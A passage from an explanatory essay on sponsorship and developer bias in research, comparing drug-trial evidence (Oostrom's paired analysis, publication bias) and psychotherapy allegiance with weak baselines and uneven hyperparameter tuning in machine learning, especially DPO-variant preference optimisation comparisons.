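Defenders of company research say the raw gap exists because trials are expensive, so a company will mostly pay for one when it expects its drug to do well. Oostrom tested this innocent explanation by changing what the analysis held fixed.

| What the analysis holds fixed | Advantage of a sponsored drug (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0.38 |
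| The sponsored drug | 0.18 |
| Both drugs in the pair | 0.17 |
| Both drugs, and the sponsored drug's dose | 0.16 |
| Both drugs, and the years since approval | 0.14 |

The explanation is partly right. The advantage falls by more than half when trials of the same drug are compared, and Oostrom agrees that companies fund more effective drugs than governments and academics do. Some of the fall, though, occurs because placebos never have a sponsor and rarely do well. An advantage of 0.17 remains among trials that compare the same two drugs, and drug quality can't explain that.

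Sponsors also chose weaker treatments to compare their drugs against. For a given drug, the comparison treatments in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials. The paired design removes this advantage too, because it compares only trials that used the same comparison treatment.

The last row of the table tests whether luck could explain the apparent effect of funding. Some drugs are approved after unusually good early results, and companies pay for most early trials. Later trials would then look worse even if funding had no influence. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect only slightly.

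The paired design does not randomly assign funders to trials, so company trials and other trials of the same two drugs may differ in ways that Oostrom could not observe, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients. The estimate also depends on how much weight large trials get. It dropped to 0.10 when Oostrom weighted the results by number of patients, though it was still statistically significant.

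### Trials that nobody sees

A bias that survives all these checks could come from how sponsors run their trials or from which trials they publish. Oostrom found little sign in the available data that it comes from how the trials are run. Trial length, size, dose, and the patients' age, sex and initial severity together accounted for an estimated 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these features could matter much more.

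Selective publication explains much more. In Oostrom's data, which included 77 unpublished trials, companies were clearly more likely to publish a trial when their drug had done well. A drug's results made little difference to whether the trial was published when the drug's maker hadn't backed it.

Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the analysis, counting each once, reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But many other trials are missing from Oostrom's data. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one included. If each of the 77 represents four trials, publication bias explains about half of the sponsorship effect. If the whole sample should be four times as large, and all the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones, publication bias explains about 90%.

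Oostrom reached the 90% figure by counting each unpublished trial 19 times, which makes the bold assumption that the trials that never surfaced had equally extreme results. If they were less extreme, the true share is lower. Sponsored drugs did worse in the unpublished trials than the same drugs did without sponsorship, so giving those trials more weight quickly shrinks the sponsorship effect. The estimates also have large standard errors. Publication bias is probably the biggest single cause of the effect, but on this evidence it could explain anywhere from a fifth of it to nearly all of it.

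The evidence here partly supports both of the first two views. Sterne said that much of the trouble lay in studies that companies never publish, and Oostrom's figures suggest the same. But a reader can't discover a missing trial by examining the design of a published one. For someone judging a single paper, the sponsor's name is one of the few visible signs that other results may exist.

If unpublished trials are the main cause of the sponsorship effect, requiring researchers to register trials in advance should shrink it. Leading medical journals began to require this in July 2005. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to that year and about 0.07 in later ones. Oostrom found no effect among registered trials, but these made up only 12% of the sample, and their difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level. Attitudes to openness were changing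 at the same time, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results still favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These trials tested many different treatments, so the gap could have the same explanations as the gaps in the older raw comparisons.

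### How a careful trial can favour its sponsor

Oostrom's estimate compares the same pairs on the same outcomes, so it excludes any advantage a sponsor gains by choosing a weak rival, picking a convenient outcome or writing a flattering conclusion. Readers of company papers are exposed to all of these practices as well.

Lexchin and colleagues describe trials that compared the antifungal drug fluconazole with a weak rival, amphotericin B taken by mouth, which the body absorbs poorly. The company marketing fluconazole paid for the trials. A trial like this can be flawlessly randomised and blinded and still provide little evidence about which drug doctors should use.

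The choice of dose can bias a comparison more subtly. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared doses that were not equivalent. Heres and colleagues found that antipsychotic trials run by competitors tended to use higher doses of risperidone (Risperdal) than trials run by its own maker. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested an optimal range of 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg, while the manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Several trials set the dose of olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 mg when its most effective dose was 20 mg.

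How quickly doctors raise the dose can affect the result too. Patients have to start risperidone gradually but can take a full dose of olanzapine from the beginning, so olanzapine has more time to work in a short trial.

The choice of patients can also decide a trial's result. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. An independent analysis in 1996 found it better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found no benefit in major depression. Both sides raised reasonable objections to the other's design. The Pfizer-backed researchers complained that earlier studies had used inadequate doses of antidepressants, and their critics replied that the new trial had enrolled people too ill for anyone to expect the herb to work.

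Some outcomes are almost certain to favour the sponsor. If a drug is known to cause little weight gain, a trial comparing it on weight with a rival notorious for causing weight gain will favour the drug and teach doctors very little. A trial may also measure an outcome that is easy to measure instead of the one that matters. Of the 192 statin trials, 189 measured only indirect signs such as cholesterol levels, rather than heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

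The statistical analysis also leaves room for choice. Some of the antipsychotic trials aimed to show that a new drug was no worse than an old one. In two of them, the researchers would have accepted a drug with just over 60% of the old one's effect as no worse. In another case, researchers found no significant difference when they estimated the missing data for patients who had dropped out, so they emphasized an analysis without those estimates, which did show one.

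Even when the results are accurate, the conclusions may go beyond them. Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, studied 370 trials and found that trial authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with nonprofit funding and 51% of trials with for-profit funding. After adjustment for how well the drug had worked and other features of the trial, the odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). Side effects didn't explain the difference either. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

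Sponsors often have enough control to make these choices. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors had entered the data independently of the sponsor and its contractors in only one of them.

Heres and colleagues thought most of the problems they had found were subtle and did not reflect any attempt to mislead. They acknowledged that they could not prove any one problem had changed a result, since that would require repeating the trial without the suspect feature. They also argued that company trials are often better run than independent ones. The nine independent trials in their collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group, which is often too few to detect a real difference.

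Their most practical suggestion was to let the competitor propose the dose and schedule for its own drug, because a manufacturer knows its product best. This would address unfair comparisons whether they came from self-interest or ignorance.

### Allegiance where little money is involved

Drug trials cannot show whether attachment to an idea has a similar effect when there is no product to sell. Oostrom studied only financial interests, partly because they are easy to assign to one drug or the other. Psychotherapy provides better evidence because its treatments have no manufacturer, although the founder of a therapy may earn something from books and training. In the 1990s, the psychotherapy researcher Lester Luborsky and colleagues argued that the results of comparisons between therapies closely followed the preferences of the researchers who ran them.

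Blinding can't remove the influence of researchers' allegiance to a therapy, because therapists always know which therapy they are giving. Dragioti and colleagues list ways this influence might work, including poor training of therapists and failure to publish disappointing results. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports that in many trials, researchers who favoured another approach did not include a serious version of humanistic therapy, which relies on empathy and gives patients little direction. The paper also cites earlier work on depression in which one kind of humanistic therapy did as well as other psychological treatments once analysts controlled for allegiance.

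Researchers disagree about whether allegiance to a therapy leads to good results or good results lead to allegiance. If allegiance rests on earlier successes, it predicts good results without causing them. The same objection came up with companies backing better drugs, but it is harder to answer here because nobody has matched pairs of therapies on the scale that Oostrom matched pairs of drugs.

In *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, Munder and colleagues indirectly tested whether researchers' allegiance to a therapy biases their results or reflects a justified preference. They examined 79 direct comparisons from 48 studies of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that the link between allegiance and outcome was stronger in studies with weaker methods. If researchers simply preferred the therapies that worked best, there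 would be no obvious reason for the link to depend on study quality. The pattern makes more sense if allegiance leads researchers to neglect the rival treatment and good methods limit the damage, though some of the preference may still be justified.

Some psychotherapy researchers have designed trials to deal with the problem. Supporters of each therapy plan and supervise the treatment of the patients who receive it, so neither side has to rely on its opponents to deliver its therapy well.

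## Whether the same effect exists in machine learning

To show a developer effect in AI research, someone would have to find methods compared both by their developers and by other people, and check whether the results depended on who made the comparison. Oostrom could do this for drugs because many trials had tested the same pairs of drugs. In computing, researchers have done something similar for a small area of bioinformatics. Most of the evidence from machine learning is less direct, and shows either how often developers' comparisons go wrong or how much scores for the same model differ between sources.

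### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is the closest equivalent to medicine's systematic reviews. It covers papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics, where the usual claim is that a neural network is faster than a conventional solver. Of the 82 papers that compared speeds, 76 claimed the new method was faster and only four reported that it was slower.

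McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 wins against two rules. The first is that the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a conventional solver can also run faster by being less accurate. The second is that the conventional solver must be efficient for the problem. Sixty of the papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two more were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains.

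One of the most cited papers introduced a network called the Fourier neural operator and reported that it was up to 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver. But the developers had timed the conventional solver at a much finer resolution than it needed to match the network's accuracy. At equal accuracy, the network was only seven times faster. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons with stronger baselines in this way, and the conventional method did better in seven of them. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

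The reviewers have an allegiance too. Hakim designed the stronger baselines, and three of them used a scheme from one of Hakim's earlier papers. As a check, the pair emailed each paper's authors and received replies about 23 of the papers. Some of the replies disagreed with the reviewers, who changed six of their 76 verdicts as a result of the exchange. In one case, the developers had already retested their own work and found that a stronger conventional solver beat a similar neural one.

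McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that go unpublished. Specialists know that physics-informed neural networks, another way of solving these equations, are slower than conventional solvers. Of 60 papers on these networks, only seven compared speeds at all, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers claiming a win, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were selected, because only the group of 76 was limited to papers that compared speeds. Even so, seven out of 60 is very low, since the researchers had all run a conventional solver themselves and must have noticed how long it took.

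This is strong evidence that developers' comparisons can be unreliable across a whole field. It doesn't measure a developer effect, because there is no group of neutral papers to show how often people with no method of their own choose weak baselines. It also shows that the problem can arise without much commercial pressure. McGreivy and Hakim did not count how many authors worked for companies, but most of these solvers were research methods and probably weren't tied to a product. They mainly blame good intentions and career incentives. People who want machine learning to be useful for science take less interest in the cases where it isn't, and journals and employers reward the successes.

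### New methods in other people's hands

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, used a design much closer to Oostrom's. They studied methods for cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair of methods, they compared the result in the paper that introduced the newer one with results in later papers by people who had developed neither. In the introducing papers, the newer method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In the later papers, the same newer methods won 64.3% of the time.

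Newer methods therefore did tend to be better, but not nearly as often as their developers reported. If the neutral papers were right that 64.3% of the newer methods were better, and all of these also won in their own papers, then the remaining 30.4 percentage points of wins came from the 35.7% that were no better. This gives a rough estimate that about 85% of the methods that were no better still won. On these assumptions, a developer's reported win should raise a reader's confidence that a new method is better only from 64% to 68%.

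That calculation uses only 19 pairs and assumes the neutral papers can be trusted. Buchka and colleagues could not give confidence intervals because the comparisons overlapped. The person extracting the data knew which papers were neutral, and they recorded which method won but not by how much. When they counted each experiment within a paper separately, the gap narrowed to 83.2% against 61.2%.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, investigated why new methods do worse in later tests. They took two pairs of rival methods for analysing biological data and tested each with the datasets, competitors and measures that its rival's developers had chosen. Three of the four did worse than in their original papers. Changing the datasets had the largest effect, even for two cancer methods whose developers had drawn on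 the same public archive. The fourth method's developers had added it to a benchmark study they had already published, so they could not have designed the test around it. Four methods are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result suggests that much of a developer's advantage can come from the design of the test.

The evidence from machine learning is less conclusive. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews variants of SMOTE, a popular technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category by interpolating between real ones. In their developers' papers, new variants beat the original in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies find that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong model and tune its decision threshold. These studies had different baselines as well as different authors, so they can't show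 which difference mattered. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites an experiment on the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to it in one shared implementation, and most did not improve performance.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

The obvious test for language models is to compare a developer's own scores with independent ones, but few models have both. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Among 181 sets of scores from more than one organisation, 94 contained a gap of more than 5%, but across all combinations with more than one reporting party, the share with such a gap was 7.2%. Both figures count gaps in either direction, so they can't show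 whether developers score themselves higher.

Large gaps can also have innocent causes. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because the evaluators used different software (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026).

Two findings point in the same direction. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most of the published scores were above the median score from a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that a developer may have reported the prompt that worked best during development, without meaning to game the test. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a case closer to alignment training, in which Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving language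 models' reasoning. They could not confirm the gains, because the papers reported much lower scores for the models before training than other sources had.

Someone could now check systematically whether developers' scores are higher than outsiders'. For a study of how to combine benchmarks, *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores with their sources and used a separate set from the testing company Artificial Analysis as a reference. Matching the two sets would show how often the developer's score is higher. It would not settle the question for training methods, because a developer who overstates every score by five points still reports the right difference between two methods.

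A search found no AI studies that test whether results favour the funder, so there is no estimate of this effect for alignment methods. Research on industry's role in AI has mostly covered other questions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looks at who funds papers and how often other researchers cite them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) warns that funding could bias results in language processing, but supports the warning with studies of drugs and nutrition.

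### A paired test for training methods

The design that worked for drugs could work for training methods too. Take two methods, A and B, and let $G$ be A's score minus B's on the same test. A researcher would collect $G$ from papers by A's developers, by B's developers and by neutral teams. Apart from chance, the three gaps would be

$$G_A = \delta + b_A, \qquad G_B = \delta - b_B, \qquad G_N = \delta$$

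Here $\delta$ is the true difference between the methods, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the extra points that each method gains when its own developers run the comparison. The true difference is the same whoever runs the test, so subtraction removes it: $b_A = G_A - G_N$ and $b_B = G_N - G_B$. Even without a neutral team, half the difference between the two developers' gaps gives the average of $b_A$ and $b_B$.

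The numbers in this example are invented:

| Who ran the comparison | A's score | B's score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's developers | 52 | 46 | +6 |
| B's developers | 47 | 51 | −4 |
| Neutral team | 50 | 48 | +2 |

A's developers gave their method an extra four points and B's developers gave theirs an extra six, for an average of five. A is better by two points, not the six its developers reported. Anyone who read only the paper by B's developers would choose the wrong method.

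One pair is not enough. If each gap also varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the five-point average has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Averaging over 20 independent pairs with a similar bias would reduce the standard error to about 0.5 points.

One row of the table will often be missing. The DPO paper came out a year before SimPO and could not have included it, and the developers of an older method may never compare it with the newer one. Buchka and colleagues managed without that row by comparing results from the newer method's developers with results from neutral teams. For alignment methods, Li's controlled comparison of DPO variants could supply some neutral results, and papers that introduce a third method could supply others. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) considers using such papers but warns that their authors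 probably give the older methods less attention than a neutral study would. A method that needs careful tuning would then look worse than it is. The paper also sets a demanding standard for neutrality, under which someone who published a new method six months ago is less neutral than someone who has often used several of the competing methods.

The researcher would need both methods' scores from each paper, along with the starting model, training data, test settings and number of runs. Many developers don't provide this. Türkoğlu used language models to classify 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and found only eight in which the developers had rerun the competing models under a single setup. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat it, while the outsiders'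 records contained 16.6%.

Even with good data, a gap between developers' results and those of neutral teams could have several causes. One is that developers may be more skilled at using their own methods. Nießl and colleagues admit that they may have chosen worse settings for the methods they tested than the developers would have. To separate skill from bias, a neutral team could choose the test and let each developer tune its own method, as supporters of rival psychotherapies have each supervised their own therapy within a trial.

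A method may also work well on a small model with clean preference data but fail on a large one with noisy data, so its developers and a neutral team could get different results and both be right about what they tested. The analysis should therefore compare only results from similar models and data, which would leave far fewer pairs to compare.

Publication bias can produce a gap even if every experiment is fair. Suppose A and B are equally good, chance moves the gap by three points as before, and developers publish only when their own method comes out ahead. The average published lead would be 2.4 points. Readers should still discount that lead, but better-run experiments would not remove it.

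### How the conditions differ from medicine

In some ways, developers of training methods have more freedom than drug companies. No regulator reviews their comparisons, and the person tuning a baseline always knows which method it is. Machine learning also has no equivalent of the trial registry that Oostrom used to estimate how many trials were missing. If most of the bias comes from unpublished results, as it may in medicine, it could be larger in machine learning and much harder to measure.

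But outsiders can repeat many of these experiments, which Heres and colleagues could not do with the antipsychotic trials. McGreivy and Hakim reran comparisons, some on a laptop, and showed how much the choice of baseline had mattered. AI is also making this work easier. For example, Intharah and colleagues used AI agents to re-implement five methods for their review.

This advantage depends on what developers release. Nießl and colleagues looked for papers with public code that would reproduce the published results, and stopped at four because most candidates lacked such code. When a company keeps its models private, readers have neither this advantage nor medicine's safeguards.

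### Interest, allegiance or carelessness

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) distinguishes preference bias, where a result unduly reflects what the researchers hoped for, from sponsorship bias, where a sponsor's involvement leads researchers to support dubious claims with too little evidence. The evidence from machine learning and bioinformatics fits preference bias better, because exaggerated wins are common in fields where most developers probably had little to sell. Money may make the exaggeration worse, but nobody seems to have compared company developers with academic ones to find out.

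Carelessness alone is a poor explanation, since careless researchers should harm their own method as often as the baseline. The bias depends on which mistakes they correct. As Buchka and colleagues point out, developers will probably look for a bug when their own method does badly, but may accept a bad result for a competitor without checking. A team can do this without noticing, and the errors that remain will tend to favour its own method. Allegiance therefore seems to be the best explanation, usually acting through carelessness.

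In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 practices that can distort or obscure results, and mark 26 of them as plausibly accidental. The 26 include tuning a rival method less thoroughly, but not choosing a weak rival. One of their examples of a weak rival comes from the launch of Claude 3, when Anthropic compared its model with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. They trace the practices partly to a publication system in which developers have to certify their own results, and partly to companies that are building products and seeking attention as well as doing science. They show that the practices can occur, but do not estimate how common they are or how much they change results.

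The developer's motive should not change how much a reader discounts a comparison for visible flaws. An undertuned baseline inflates the new method's lead by the same amount whether the developer acted out of greed, loyalty or haste. Motive matters more for hidden flaws, because a company with a product to protect has an extra reason to withhold disappointing runs. Its comparisons therefore deserve a larger discount than those of an academic team that releases everything.

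If the advantage comes from the developers' skill, how much to discount the reported gain depends on who will use the method. The developers' own lab can expect the full gain, but another lab should expect less, at least at first.

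## Whether the rival method was tuned as carefully as the new one

Developers usually choose a method's hyperparameters by trying several settings and keeping the best. A developer who tries more settings for the new method than for the baseline will tend to report a win even if the two methods are equally good.

### What extra tries are worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, and every setting of either one gives a score from the same normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The developer runs the baseline once, tries $n$ settings of the new method and reports the best of them.

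The best score stays below a given level only if all $n$ scores do. The probability of that is $\Phi(z)^n$, where $z$ is the level in standard deviations above the mean and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single score falls below it. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, which has the average

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + s\,e_n, \qquad e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

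Here $\varphi$ is the normal density, or bell curve. The table gives some values of $e_n$, which is how far the best setting is expected to score above an average one.

| Settings tried ($n$) | Expected lead, in standard deviations ($e_n$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 48 | 2.23 |
| 150 | 2.65 |

If developers try 20 settings for the new method and report the best result, but try only one for the baseline, the new method will lead by about 1.9 standard deviations on average even if the two methods are equally good. If the standard deviation across settings is 3 points, that lead is 5.6 points, the same as the gap in the invented results table comparing an older method with a new one.

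The new method would also win about 95% of the time, because each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to the new method. With false wins that common, a reported win should hardly change a reader's mind.

Most of the advantage comes from the first few tries. If the developer tries six settings for the baseline instead of one, the expected lead falls from 1.87 to 0.60 standard deviations.

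Some settings score higher because they are better, and others because they were lucky on the particular test or training run. Retesting the chosen setting on new questions with a new seed removes the luck, but luck may account for only a small part of the variation in scores. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) reconstructed one paper's practice of choosing settings by their test scores and found that it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. A better setting will keep its lead in a retest, so a held-out evaluation does not correct for a baseline that was never given a good setting.

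The model overstates the advantage of tuning in some respects. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar scores, so trying 20 settings may help only as much as five or ten independent tries. Developers also rarely pick the baseline's setting at random. They usually use a recommended one, which should be better than average.

For example, if Meng and colleagues ran every combination in the SimPO paper's search table, they tried 48 settings for SimPO (four learning rates for each of 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$) and 12 for DPO. By the formula, the extra tries give SimPO an advantage of 0.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of scores across settings is about 2 points, that advantage is about 1.2 points, well short of the 3.8 to 6.4 points by which SimPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

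Their results also show that the number of combinations tried explains little of SimPO's win. The baseline R-DPO, a version of DPO with a penalty on length, had as many combinations as SimPO, but SimPO still beat it by 4.1 and 4.8 points on the two Mistral models. SLiC-HF, an older method, had more combinations than SimPO and did much worse.

The choice of range is harder to judge. Meng and colleagues tried only two values of $\beta$ for SimPO, 2.0 and 2.5, which suggests that earlier experiments had already shown them where to look. The search table doesn't list any such experiments. Meng and colleagues themselves warn that earlier researchers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baseline scores that were too low.

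### How much the settings matter for DPO

How many points these extra tries add depends on how much scores vary between settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models. They varied $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. One of their 11 benchmarks was an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

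On the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model, the best and worst of 16 DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over SFT was 176 points, or a 73% win rate. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point, so a developer who used one of them for the baseline would conclude that DPO does harm.

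If the 16 scores were roughly normally distributed, a range of 295 points implies a standard deviation $s$ of about 84. The best of 20 settings would score about 156 points higher than a randomly chosen one, which is nearly as much as DPO gains over SFT. Mahadik and colleagues trained only once with each setting, so some of the range is due to chance.

A developer can't safely reuse settings that worked well on another model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings on every Qwen3 model, and the one they would have chosen on the 1.7B model was the worst of the nine on the 4B model. On the 8B and 14B models, the best setting for one preference dataset was the worst of the nine for another.

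Validation loss, which is DPO's loss on data kept out of training, was also a poor guide. On average, the setting with the lowest validation loss gave a model about halfway between the best and the worst. A developer could therefore tune a baseline carefully and still leave it well short of its best performance.

Searching the same range for every method can also favour one of them. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched learning rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$ for all their methods, including SimPO. Meng and colleagues had searched from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$ and chose a rate below $1\times10^{-6}$ for SimPO on three of their four models. The two studies did not use all the same models, so the higher range may have suited SimPO, but its best rate could easily have been below that range.

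The length of training can matter as much as the learning rate. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) combined parts of several DPO variants into a new method and compared it with the originals on AlpacaEval 2, using a Llama 3 model. They reported results after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after three. For the three-epoch comparison, they also adjusted the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

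| Method | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Win rate after three epochs, warm-up adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.95 | 43.65 |
| SimPO | 47.96 | 48.40 |
| RainbowPO | 48.08 | 51.66 |

DPO gained 5.7 points without any change to its loss function. Longer training alone raised its score to 41.88, and the new warm-up added the rest of the gain. SimPO barely improved, so its lead over DPO fell from 10.0 points to 4.8.

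RainbowPO led DPO by 10.1 points after one epoch of training and 8.0 after three, while its lead over SimPO grew from 0.1 points to 3.3. A paper that trained every method for one epoch would therefore make SimPO look better against RainbowPO than a paper that used three. Zhao and colleagues published both comparisons, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

Meng and colleagues trained every method for one epoch because preliminary tests suggested that this was generally best. They used different preference data, so DPO might not have gained as much from longer training in their experiment. Even so, training every method for the same number of epochs could have lowered DPO's score by a few points, although it looks neutral.

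### Starting scores and borrowed scores

Sometimes the baseline is the model before training. It has no training settings to tune, but its score still depends on how the developer runs the test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven reinforcement-learning papers in 2025 and found that most had understated the starting model's score for this reason. In several cases, the starting model scored higher than the trained model when tested properly.

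The papers didn't always describe their tests fully, so Chandak and colleagues had to guess at the causes. They suggest unsuitable prompt formats, software that missed correct answers, poor choices of temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) and limits on answer length. Any of these can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. If training then teaches the model to answer in the format the test expects, its score will rise even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

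In one of the seven papers, rewarding a Qwen maths model at random raised its score on a maths test by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8. The paper put the model's starting score at about 49%, but other papers put it at about 64%. Measured from the higher starting score, each gain would be about 15 points smaller.

One reasonable objection is that a better test might also have raised the trained models' scores, leaving the gains as large as before. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because the developers had not released those models. Their analysis shows that the papers provide too little evidence for the gains, but the gains may still be real.

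Developers sometimes copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running the method again. This can protect the baseline from poor tuning. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024) ran DPO and SimPO but used the SimPO team's published AlpacaEval 2 scores whenever they were higher. On a Llama 3 model with a published DPO score of 40.3, MIPO led DPO by 3.3 points.

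Jang also trained the same model on a different preference dataset, this time comparing the new method with Jang's own DPO run. The DPO run scored 25.1, which was 9.1 points behind the new method. Meng and colleagues had measured 26.0 for that Llama 3 model before any preference training, so DPO apparently hadn't improved the score at all. Perhaps the second dataset suited DPO badly, but poorly chosen settings would produce the same result.

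Baseline scores copied from another paper are reliable only if the two experiments match. Podstawski studied methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. In one paper's main comparison, all 32 baseline scores were identical to those in an earlier paper. Elsewhere, two papers reported scores 12.5 points apart for the same method on the same split of the data.

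Podstawski also gave each of four low-compute baselines 50 tuning trials. The best of them used no language model, and it came within 2.3 points of the top published score on the median task. The published methods were still significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where Podstawski could run a statistical test. The field's claims therefore held up better than those about fluid simulation, where stronger baselines overturned most of the results that McGreivy and Hakim reran.

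### Twenty methods with the same settings

Li ran the largest of these comparisons for alignment training. Li built a single program for 51 training methods, so that methods of the same type differ only in the loss and share everything else, including the starting model, the data and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights).

For the main experiment, Li trained a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to 7,473 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. Li tested the trained models on 1,319 other problems from the same dataset.

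Plain DPO got 49.8% of them right. Eleven of the 19 variants had a higher average and eight had a lower one. Because 19 comparisons will produce some apparent wins by chance, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. No variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.013. SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

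Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO, but the results are less decisive. The gap between the best and worst variants was nearly 16 points. A variant whose scores varied as much as DPO's needed a lead of about six points to pass the test with five runs. ORPO and another variant, DPOP, which led by 3.9 points, may be real improvements that the experiment was too small to confirm.

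Li also compared a smaller group of methods on models of different sizes, and the order almost reversed between 1.5B and 7B.

| Method | Correct answers, 1.5B model (%) | Correct answers, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last to first in the ranking, and SFT went from first to last. IPO and KTO, two more variants of DPO, were the only adjacent methods to keep their relative order.

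Li trained only weights added to the 7B model, but this probably does not explain why the order changed, since full training gave similar results on a 3B model. However, each 7B figure is effectively from a single run, because a software fault made runs with different seeds identical.

SimPO's success at 7B came partly from answer format, because the main scoring rule accepts only answers laid out in the expected way. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO's score falls to 81.0%, behind DPO, IPO and KTO.

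The differences nearly vanished on other tests. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 apart on a set of competition maths problems. The gap was also about 0.5 points on three tests of general reasoning, where no method moved the model more than 0.3 points from its starting score. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained for. But if training on school maths barely affects general reasoning whichever method is used, those tests can't show which method is better.

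### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

Li gave every method the same learning rate, and gave DPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO the same $\beta$ of 0.1. Sharing one $\beta$ was unfair because it has a different role in each loss. DPO multiplies it by a difference in the total log-probability of an answer, which can be large. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead, so the difference is much smaller and SimPO needs a larger $\beta$.

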